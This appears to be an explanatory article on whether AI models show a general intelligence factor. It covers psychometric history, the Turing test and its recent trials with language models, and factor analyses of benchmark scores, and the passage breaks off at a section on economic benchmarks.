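# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems

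## What a general factor is, and how machine intelligence was first tested

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. Researchers now ask whether AI systems show the same tendency, so that a model that beats another at mathematics also tends to beat it at law, coding and puzzles. If so, one number could rank models with little loss of information, and results in one field would predict results in untested fields fairly well. Otherwise, "general capability" is a loose name for a set of separate abilities, and evaluators have to measure each one.

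The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers give to many models. Results from several benchmarks form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Researchers then check whether the models that score high on one benchmark also score high on the others. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than 120 years, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their methods.

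### The positive manifold

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the founding result in *General Intelligence* in 1904. He compared schoolboys' rankings in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of measures, he calculated a correlation, a number from −1 (the rankings are reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the rankings match perfectly).

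| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with an average of 0.61. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that the values shrink almost without exception down each column. Classics has the highest correlations with nearly everything, and music and pitch have the lowest. He inferred that the subjects correlate because they all draw on one common function, to different degrees. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with this function at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for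 telling weights apart.

Those figures rest on a few dozen children and a large statistical correction. Spearman used two formulas to estimate how far sensory and intellectual ability share a common element. Twice, one formula gave a correlation above 1, which is impossible, and he averaged it with the lower estimate from the other. He wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted the law even as a general principle. Later evidence did support the positive manifold itself. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and cite studies that found the pattern in many cultures and in several other species, including dogs and orangutans.

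### From correlations to a factor

A table of fifteen correlations is easy to read by eye, but a table of several hundred is not, so researchers use principal component analysis to condense it. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

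Suppose three benchmarks, in mathematics, law and coding, each correlate at 0.7 with the other two. If the scores are rescaled so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of that variance it accounts for. Because the correlations are equal, the first component weights the three scores equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.3 each and capture contrasts such as "better at mathematics than at law". The first component therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 3 units of variance, or 80%, and a model's position on it comes close to summarizing all three scores.

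A loading measures how strongly one benchmark is tied to a component. It is usually the correlation between the two, which here is the square root of 0.8, or 0.89. Some papers instead report the weights used to compute the component, which here would be 0.58 each. Loadings from different papers are therefore not always on the same scale.

Factor analysis instead treats each score as a combination of an unobserved factor and a remainder specific to that test, which includes luck. If there is a single factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.7, each loading is then 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 80% for the first principal component. The factor's share is lower because principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including noise, while factor analysis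 models only the variance the tests share. The general factor, written *g* in human psychology, is the single dimension that accounts for most of that shared variance.

Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test performance. David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a typical range of 40 to 60% for the first principal component. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he also cites work in which general factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95. AI results are usually compared with these percentages, but a short battery inflates the first component's share. If all tests correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance with three tests, 55% with ten and barely more than 50% with a hundred. For Spearman's six measures, it accounts for about 68%. A battery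 of near-duplicates, such as three sets of school arithmetic problems, would produce a very large first component that had little to do with generality.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, because some columns resemble each other by luck, and that component tends to be larger when there are fewer test-takers. To guard against this, parallel analysis shuffles the scores within each column, which destroys any real relation between columns, and recomputes the eigenvalues. The analyst repeats this many times and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of their counterparts from the shuffled data. An older rule of thumb keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which retains more noise.

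No such rule protects against a badly mixed sample. In one of Spearman's smaller series, sensory acuity and intelligence correlated at −0.25, but the correlation became +0.41 once he removed the influence of age, which was related to both. He thought the series was too small to prove anything except that this danger exists. Release date can also distort correlations among AI models, though it raises them rather than lowering them. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations whatever the structure of ability within any one generation.

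### A summary or a cause

Even if a large first factor survives all these checks, it may not be produced by a single thing inside the test-taker. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity defined as the first component of a battery of tests, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. Proposed causes have included a "mental energy" (Spearman's later idea), the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and a particular network in the brain. Rival theories explain the correlations by many overlapping or mutually reinforcing skills, so they accept psychometric *g* but reject psychological *g*.

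The mathematics cannot show which of these explanations is right, and Spearman did not claim in 1904 that it could. He noted that two men's fortunes will rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock, whereas the weather and sunspots may be connected through a more complicated interaction of forces. A correlation shows that two series have something in common, but not what it is. The difference matters for AI because, if one underlying capacity drives all the scores, improving it should also improve performance on tasks that no benchmark covers. If the scores rise together only because developers work on everything at once, the gains may not carry over to those tasks.

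Psychologists place broad abilities beneath the general factor, and two of them recur in work on AI. Fluid ability is the ability to solve new problems without a learned method. The standard example of a test for it is Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Crystallised ability is the ability to use acquired knowledge and skills, as in a vocabulary test. Whether a benchmark measures fluid or crystallised ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a puzzle meant to test reasoning tests memory instead if the solutions were in the model's training data.

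Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities relative to the human pattern. A jagged model might outdo specialists at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. Factor analysis can miss jaggedness because correlations don't depend on average scores. If every model's score on a puzzle benchmark fell by forty points, the correlations would not change, even though all the models would be much worse at puzzles. A group of models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all share a weakness.

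### Turing's imitation game

The first well-known proposal for testing machine intelligence was a game rather than a battery of tests. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. The game has three players, who communicate by typed text. In its first form, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

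Turing designed his test to cover many subjects. The question-and-answer method suited "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his specimen questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. He later explains that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes deliberately, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. He concedes that a machine might fail the test because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He replies that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine succeeds.

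Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Organisers of later contests often treated this as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that it was a forecast.

Controlled trials with language models came much later. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a two-player version, in which the judge talks to one partner at a time. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, which was still less often than they did real people. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025, used a stricter three-player version. Students and paid online participants talked to a person and a machine at once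 for up to five minutes and then picked the human, and the paper analysed 1,023 of these games. When prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang, GPT-4.5 was picked over the real person in 73% of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. When the prompt told them only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, the rates were 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa.

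Not everyone accepts that this was Turing's test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit and also ran the man-and-woman game for the baseline Turing had specified. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games between a man and a woman, and in 36 of 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed the earlier tests because the games were short. Their data give this little support, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The fifteen-minute repeat also counts against it. The model and its instructions more likely explain the difference, because GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and the prompt asked for formal language.

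A later model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail, and they let it write its own role prompt. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the study could have missed a moderate skill at spotting the machine. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and those who relied on language did worse than chance. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world.

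The American transcripts support the same conclusion. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He and Jones see the passes as more than trickery, because in the three-player game a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. Seeming human is a real skill, but it is a poor guide to a machine's other abilities. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games and GPT-4o, without a persona, won 21%, although GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions and ELIZA can do neither. A change of prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without teaching it any mathematics, law or coding.

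Even a perfect version of the game could not show whether machine ability has one main dimension or several. It gives each system only one score, its win rate, so there are no other scores to correlate it with. To answer the question, researchers need separate scores on many kinds of task from a large number of models.

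## Ilić and Gignac's factor analysis of 591 language models

By early 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had published benchmark results for thousands of them. On 8 March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models and analysed them as psychologists analyse the scores of people who have all sat the same tests.

Many entries were near-copies. Anyone can take a published model, train it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning) or merge it with another, and upload the result under a new name. A hundred copies of one model provide little more information than one. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models with a clustering program and dropped those that were no longer on the site, which left 2,415. When models had nearly the same name and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), they kept only one,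 which reduced the sample to 591. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Ilić and Gignac chose twelve tests and classified them using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy from narrow to broad to general. Nine of the twelve come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Broad ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation of a scene), GSM8K (school word problems), elementary mathematics questions that call for reasoning |
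| Quantitative knowledge | One set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, two sets of school mathematics |
| Reading and writing | European history, US history, Winogrande (decide which of two nouns fills a gap) |
| Domain knowledge | Law and ethics, health, miscellaneous facts |

All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. However, the human groupings of tests did not fit the models well. For example, HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which is in another group, but at only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics test in its own group.

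### From one factor to a general factor plus a smaller one

Ilić and Gignac planned to fit the full human hierarchy, with four broad abilities and a general factor above them. The fitted model gave two of the abilities a negative residual variance, which is impossible, so they looked for a structure in the data instead. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly.

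Analysts judge the fit of a proposed factor structure by comparing the correlations it implies with the observed ones. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) measures how far the structure improves on a baseline in which the tests are unrelated, with a penalty for complexity. A value near 1 is ideal, and 0.95 is the usual minimum. A model with one factor scored 0.814, and a model with two factors scored only 0.870. The two factors correlated at 0.78, which suggests something general behind both.

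Parallel analysis and the TLI can disagree because parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is larger than chance would produce, while the TLI reflects whether one dimension reproduces every correlation. Here, one dimension could not. The two history tests correlated at 0.97, so each would need a loading of about 0.985 on a single factor. European history correlated at 0.62 with the elementary mathematics test and at 0.80 with the algebra and statistics set, which would give those two loadings of about 0.63 and 0.81. The correlation between them should then be 0.63 × 0.81, or 0.51. It was actually 0.73, so the mathematics tests have something in common that they do not share with history.

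Ilić and Gignac accepted a bifactor structure. Every test loads on a general factor, and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a second, smaller factor that is uncorrelated with the first. They added three allowances for pairs of tests that resembled each other too closely, such as the two history exams.

| Fit statistic | What it measures | Usual standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a baseline of unrelated tests | At least 0.95 | 0.984 |
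| TLI | The same, with a penalty for complexity | At least 0.95 | 0.977 |
| RMSEA | Misfit beyond chance, relative to the structure's complexity | At most 0.08 | 0.089 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and implied correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.025 |

The RMSEA does not meet its standard. Ilić and Gignac accepted the structure anyway because the typical gap was so small and because simulations show that the RMSEA is too sensitive to leftover correlations between pairs of tests. That is a reasonable defence, but a bigger weakness is that they reached this structure after three others had failed, and adjusted it to the same scores on which they then measured its fit. The good results show that the structure describes these 591 models well, but only a new sample of models could test whether it could have been predicted.

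In the accepted structure, the general factor has an average loading of 0.81 and accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The second factor's loadings average 0.50. Omega hierarchical, which estimates how much of the variation in models' total scores comes from the general factor, is 0.94, so a simple total score on these tests is a good measure of the factor.

The algebra and statistics set had the highest general loading, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac suggest that mathematics requires precision and error correction, which also help with other tasks. The loading may also be high partly because the analysis gives the mathematics tests no second factor. Knowledge and reading tests have one, which captures what is specific to them, but most of what the mathematics tests share is included in the general factor.

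The general factor is stronger in language models than in people partly because the models' tests were more reliable. The tests were long (a median of about 300 questions), and models do not get tired or anxious, so chance weakened the correlations less than it does in human data. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial, memory or speed tests, which inflates a general factor. Neither explanation seems to account for the whole gap. The average correlation among the six shortest machine tests was still 0.63, while the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, a standard human IQ battery, correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

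Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The rank correlation with parameter count was 0.62 and the ordinary correlation 0.54. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and gradual beyond 30 billion. Scores on the second factor stopped rising at a much smaller model size, and the ordinary correlation was only 0.11. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the general factor unexplained. Training data, training time and tuning methods presumably account for much of it, but Ilić and Gignac lacked that information for most of the models.

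### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor general intelligence, for two reasons. The simpler one was that their data lacked spatial tests. The other was that Gignac and E. T. Szodorai had earlier defined intelligence as the capacity to complete *novel* tasks. Achievement is performance on the kind of task one has already studied. A student who has worked through every past paper may do very well in an exam without being quick to learn anything new, and a language model may likewise do well on tests because it has trained on a large part of the internet.

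The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar complaint in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the game its engineers had built it to play. He proposed a harder challenge, in which experts would write new IQ tests for the machine and it would take them without any help prepared for the occasion. Ilić and Gignac grant that language models partly meet this challenge, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But models often fail to transfer a skill to a new setting and make mistakes that people of modest ability avoid. Gignac and Szodorai had concluded that "artificial achievement" describes current systems better than "artificial intelligence". In their 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac take this view seriously but leave the question open, and use the neutral term "artificial general ability".

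The correlations alone cannot show whether higher-scoring models are quicker to learn something new, because more and better training data could by itself raise a model's scores on every test. The battery was also poorly suited to separating these two explanations, because none of its twelve tests was a pure measure of fluid reasoning. Two of the three tests in the fluid reasoning group were school mathematics.

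### Three factors in 29 models

A year earlier, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They took 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark suite, and found mostly positive correlations between tasks, with an average of 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which finds the point after which adding another factor barely improves the fit. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, and they concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

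The fit was weak by every standard in the table above, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this from so few models, and they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, which produced nearly the same three groups of tasks. This suggests that the groups don't depend on the method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so the second could not correct for an unrepresentative sample.

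Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the reasoning factor. The next highest score was 1.04, for an Anthropic model, and most of the others scored below zero. The two OpenAI models account for nearly 80% of the variance in reasoning scores, so the factor largely reflects the difference between them and all the other models.

The three factors also don't rule out a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. The weakest correlation, between reasoning and language modelling, was 0.22, with a margin of error that includes zero.

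The study's best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of merely continuing a text. Instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Some trade-off is expected, since language modelling here means predicting the next piece of ordinary text, and instruction tuning trains a model to do something else. Still, if one procedure raises one score and lowers another, a single number cannot describe its effect.

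### Why the counts differ

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) later tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and preferred a general factor with a smaller factor for each benchmark. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) described 5,055 models with three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 56 MMLU subjects departs from one general direction, rather than counting factors.

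| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers set the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then fit | One general factor, one smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | One general factor, six smaller |
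| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 questions from 6 benchmarks | Stability and ease of interpretation | Three factors |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,272 | 56 subjects | One general direction by definition | One direction, with some subjects far from it |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for keeping factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows that the number of factors can depend on the rule even within a single dataset. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance, which looks like general ability, but parallel analysis keeps up to three. For predicting unseen results, two factors sometimes worked better than three, and so did more than three. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule, keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and also aiming to cover 85% of the variance. If one factor explained 70%, they would still need others to reach that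 target, however minor. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

Researchers also choose, less visibly, whether to let factors correlate. Suppose ten tests fall into two groups of five, with correlations of 0.8 within a group and 0.6 between groups. These data can be described by a general factor that accounts for 70% of the variance and a second factor, a contrast between the groups, that accounts for 10%. Varimax, a popular procedure, keeps factors uncorrelated while making each test load mainly on one of them. Here it gives two factors that each account for 40%. The two descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well, but the second has no general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) therefore warns against such rotations when the question is whether one factor dominates. Maimon and colleagues kept their factors uncorrelated, and Huang and Gu used varimax, so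 neither study is good evidence against a general factor.

Different tests also produce different factors. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes next-word prediction, which Ilić and Gignac's battery does not. Subjects that make up more of a battery also tend to be closer to its general factor. A mathematics set was closest to the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's analysis, where five of the twelve tests were mathematical and the others had a second factor of their own. Mathematics was furthest from the general direction in the analysis by Xie and colleagues, who also used MMLU results from Hugging Face. They defined that direction as the one closest, on average, to all 56 subjects, most of which are fields like psychology, history, law and medicine.

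The number of models limits how finely researchers can divide abilities. Burnell and colleagues had 351 correlations to explain using only 29 models. With that few models, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.73 across 591 unrelated models would be accurate to within about 0.04.

But many of the models are related. Only about 2% of the 4,272 models that Xie and colleagues studied came from the official accounts of major developers. Volunteers and small groups made the rest by tuning or merging a few originals. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and warn that it makes results look more precise than they are and biases the structure towards the dominant families. If a sample consisted of 500 variants of a strong model and 500 of a weak one, every test would separate the two families, so every pair of tests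 would correlate strongly, although the sample would in effect contain only two models. Ilić and Gignac's pruning helps, but it relied heavily on names, and two descendants of the same model can have different names. Their sample therefore contains fewer than 591 independent cases.

### What the 2026 studies add

The early results are now dated. Burnell and colleagues studied GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and half of Ilić and Gignac's models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. A figure like 65.6% applies to small, mostly open models of early 2024, and we can infer little from it about the leading systems of late 2026. The large 2026 studies have the same limitation because they too rely on public leaderboards of open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a smaller analysis, instead uses data from the testing company Artificial Analysis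 and reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The 2026 work mainly adds detail, because it uses answers to individual questions as well as total scores. Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects, and the ranking of models on most subjects almost exactly matched their ranking along the general direction. They measured how far each subject departed from the general direction as the sine of the angle between the two, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. The median was 0.106, equivalent to a correlation of 0.99. College mathematics had the largest departure, at 0.749, equivalent to a correlation of 0.66, and its ranking of the models correlated at only 0.44 with the general ranking. Abstract algebra, a set of obscure global facts and a test of moral scenarios also had large departures.

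Guessing may explain some of this, because many of the mathematics questions were too hard for these models, and scores close to chance correlate poorly with other scores. It probably does not explain all of it, because college mathematics, school mathematics and physics depart from the general direction in a similar way, which suggests that some models really do specialise in quantitative subjects. Xie and colleagues conclude that a single general trait "may be insufficient", especially for these subjects. Even within one multiple-choice exam, where the general factor is about as strong as it ever gets, a model's overall rank is a poor guide to its rank in college mathematics.

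Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions at random among the six benchmarks and refitted their factor structures. The more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the smaller factors correspond to the abilities they are named after. The general factor was more robust and stayed stable whichever questions they sampled.

Rankings based on such factors are less reliable at the top. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Huang and Gu calculated margins of error for their rankings and found that, on every factor, any of the five highest-scoring models could plausibly be first. Many of the margins covered dozens or hundreds of places.

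Hardy and colleagues also separate the effects of model size and tuning, finding that size raises nearly all abilities together while tuning changes particular skills. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale and 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests a good deal of knowledge. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks changed by 0.13 or less. Instruction tuning slightly lowered the general factor but raised the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark by 1.82. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size.

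## Epoch AI's two explanations of why benchmark scores rise together

Model size may be one reason a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has suggested two broader explanations. Scores may rise together because models have a single underlying ability, or because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time.

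The answer matters for Epoch's Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale using scores from 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of these, so Epoch uses the models tested on several to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. A model gets a higher score for doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

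### The first component and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which followed the release of Google's Gemini 3, applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight, at 0.30, and even the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a weight of 0.19. The first component's share of the variance was smaller than the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac found in their 591 models, but Epoch's benchmarks cover a much wider range of tasks, including video, games and computer use as well as exam questions.

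Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of what random data would produce, and the remaining components looked like noise. Seven benchmarks make up most of the second component:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
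| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its overall level would suggest. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". All ten models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different profiles.

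Many scores were missing, so Epoch filled them in with average scores from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. A model with high known scores therefore tends to get high estimates for its missing ones, which probably makes the first component look larger than it is. The method may exaggerate Claudiness too, because the models most similar to a Claude model are likely to be other Claude models.

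### The deep world and the contingent world

In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all these abilities, and progress stays broad only as long as the investment continues.

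Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability drove them all or developers improved many separate abilities at once. If mathematics, coding and law were completely separate abilities, but a developer added ten points to each score with every release, the three scores would still correlate perfectly across releases. Differences between companies would also make scores correlate, since a rich company can buy more data and expert help in every field.

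The history of AI includes examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy such data if training in one field improved all the others. Epoch acknowledges, however, that they might be buying it even if the training does generalise.

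Epoch suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what developers put in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which skews the choice of benchmark. Epoch has since published one candidate, a test based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, and compares each model's score with the one predicted from Epoch's general index.

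### Overlapping skills and other causes

Even a close match on an unusual test would not prove that a single ability is responsible. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can have a general factor without any general ability, as long as the tests draw on some of the same skills.

Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Each skill in one test has a 60% chance of being in another, so two tests share 36 skills on average. If every skill contributes one unit of variance, each test has a variance of 60. Only the shared skills make two scores vary together, so with 36 shared skills the covariance is 36 and the correlation is 36/60, or 0.6. Any two tests must share at least 20 skills, so no pair could correlate below 0.33. In a battery of ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64% of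 the variance.

In Thomson's theory, if one test draws on a fraction *p* of the skills and another on a fraction *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. This has the same form as the correlation in a one-factor model, which is the product of the two tests' loadings. Thomson's theory and a single general ability therefore predict the same table of correlations, apart from chance variation in how much the tests overlap.

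In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a more recent theory, mutualism, which adds development over time. In this theory, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because progress in one helps another grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes reading easier. Something similar could happen in a language model if learning to code helped it learn step-by-step reasoning.

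Scores also rise together because of how developers build models. A large collection of web pages contains mathematics, law and code, so a developer that gathers more pages or filters them better can improve all three. A larger model can retain more of this material, whatever the subject. Release date is only a proxy for everything that developers improved between models. All of these factors are compatible with either of Epoch's two explanations, since a larger model might have more of one general ability or just more separate skills.

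### Removing model size and release date

If size causes the correlations, they should disappear among models of the same size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then measured how far each model's actual score was above or below the curve. Correlating these differences across tasks shows whether models that are unusually good for their size at one task also tend to be at others.

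The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains. An average of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between human ability tests.

Kearns argues for treating the general factor as a stand-in for model size, mainly on the basis of a new statistical model that includes parameter count and allows for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis and 41% in the new model. But a version that allowed for the S-shape and left out parameter count also gave 41%, so the drop came from rescaling the scores, not from accounting for size. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original general factor.

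Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish parameter counts, so Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford used release date instead in *One Capability or Many?*. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu's main analysis covers the 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

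Parallel analysis kept only one factor. To measure how dominant it was, Zhu extracted three factors and found that the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance they explained together. Zhu then removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

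Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would count as evidence of a strong date effect, and reports that the result failed to meet that standard. Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which size alone accounted for the fall from 72% to 41%. The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. The drop was 24.1 points across 89 models with one entry each, and 16.5 points in a subset of 58 configurations with known training compute.

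These adjustments have two limits that more data would not remove. Newer and larger models may have more of a real general ability, in which case adjusting for date or size removes part of that ability too. A factor that remains after the adjustment also need not be a single ability. For example, if two companies release models in the same month, the one with the larger budget may have improved every separate skill by more.

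### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. One of them, GDPval, uses tasks from professional jobs. If such work needs a distinct ability, these four benchmarks should share something that the academic ones lack.

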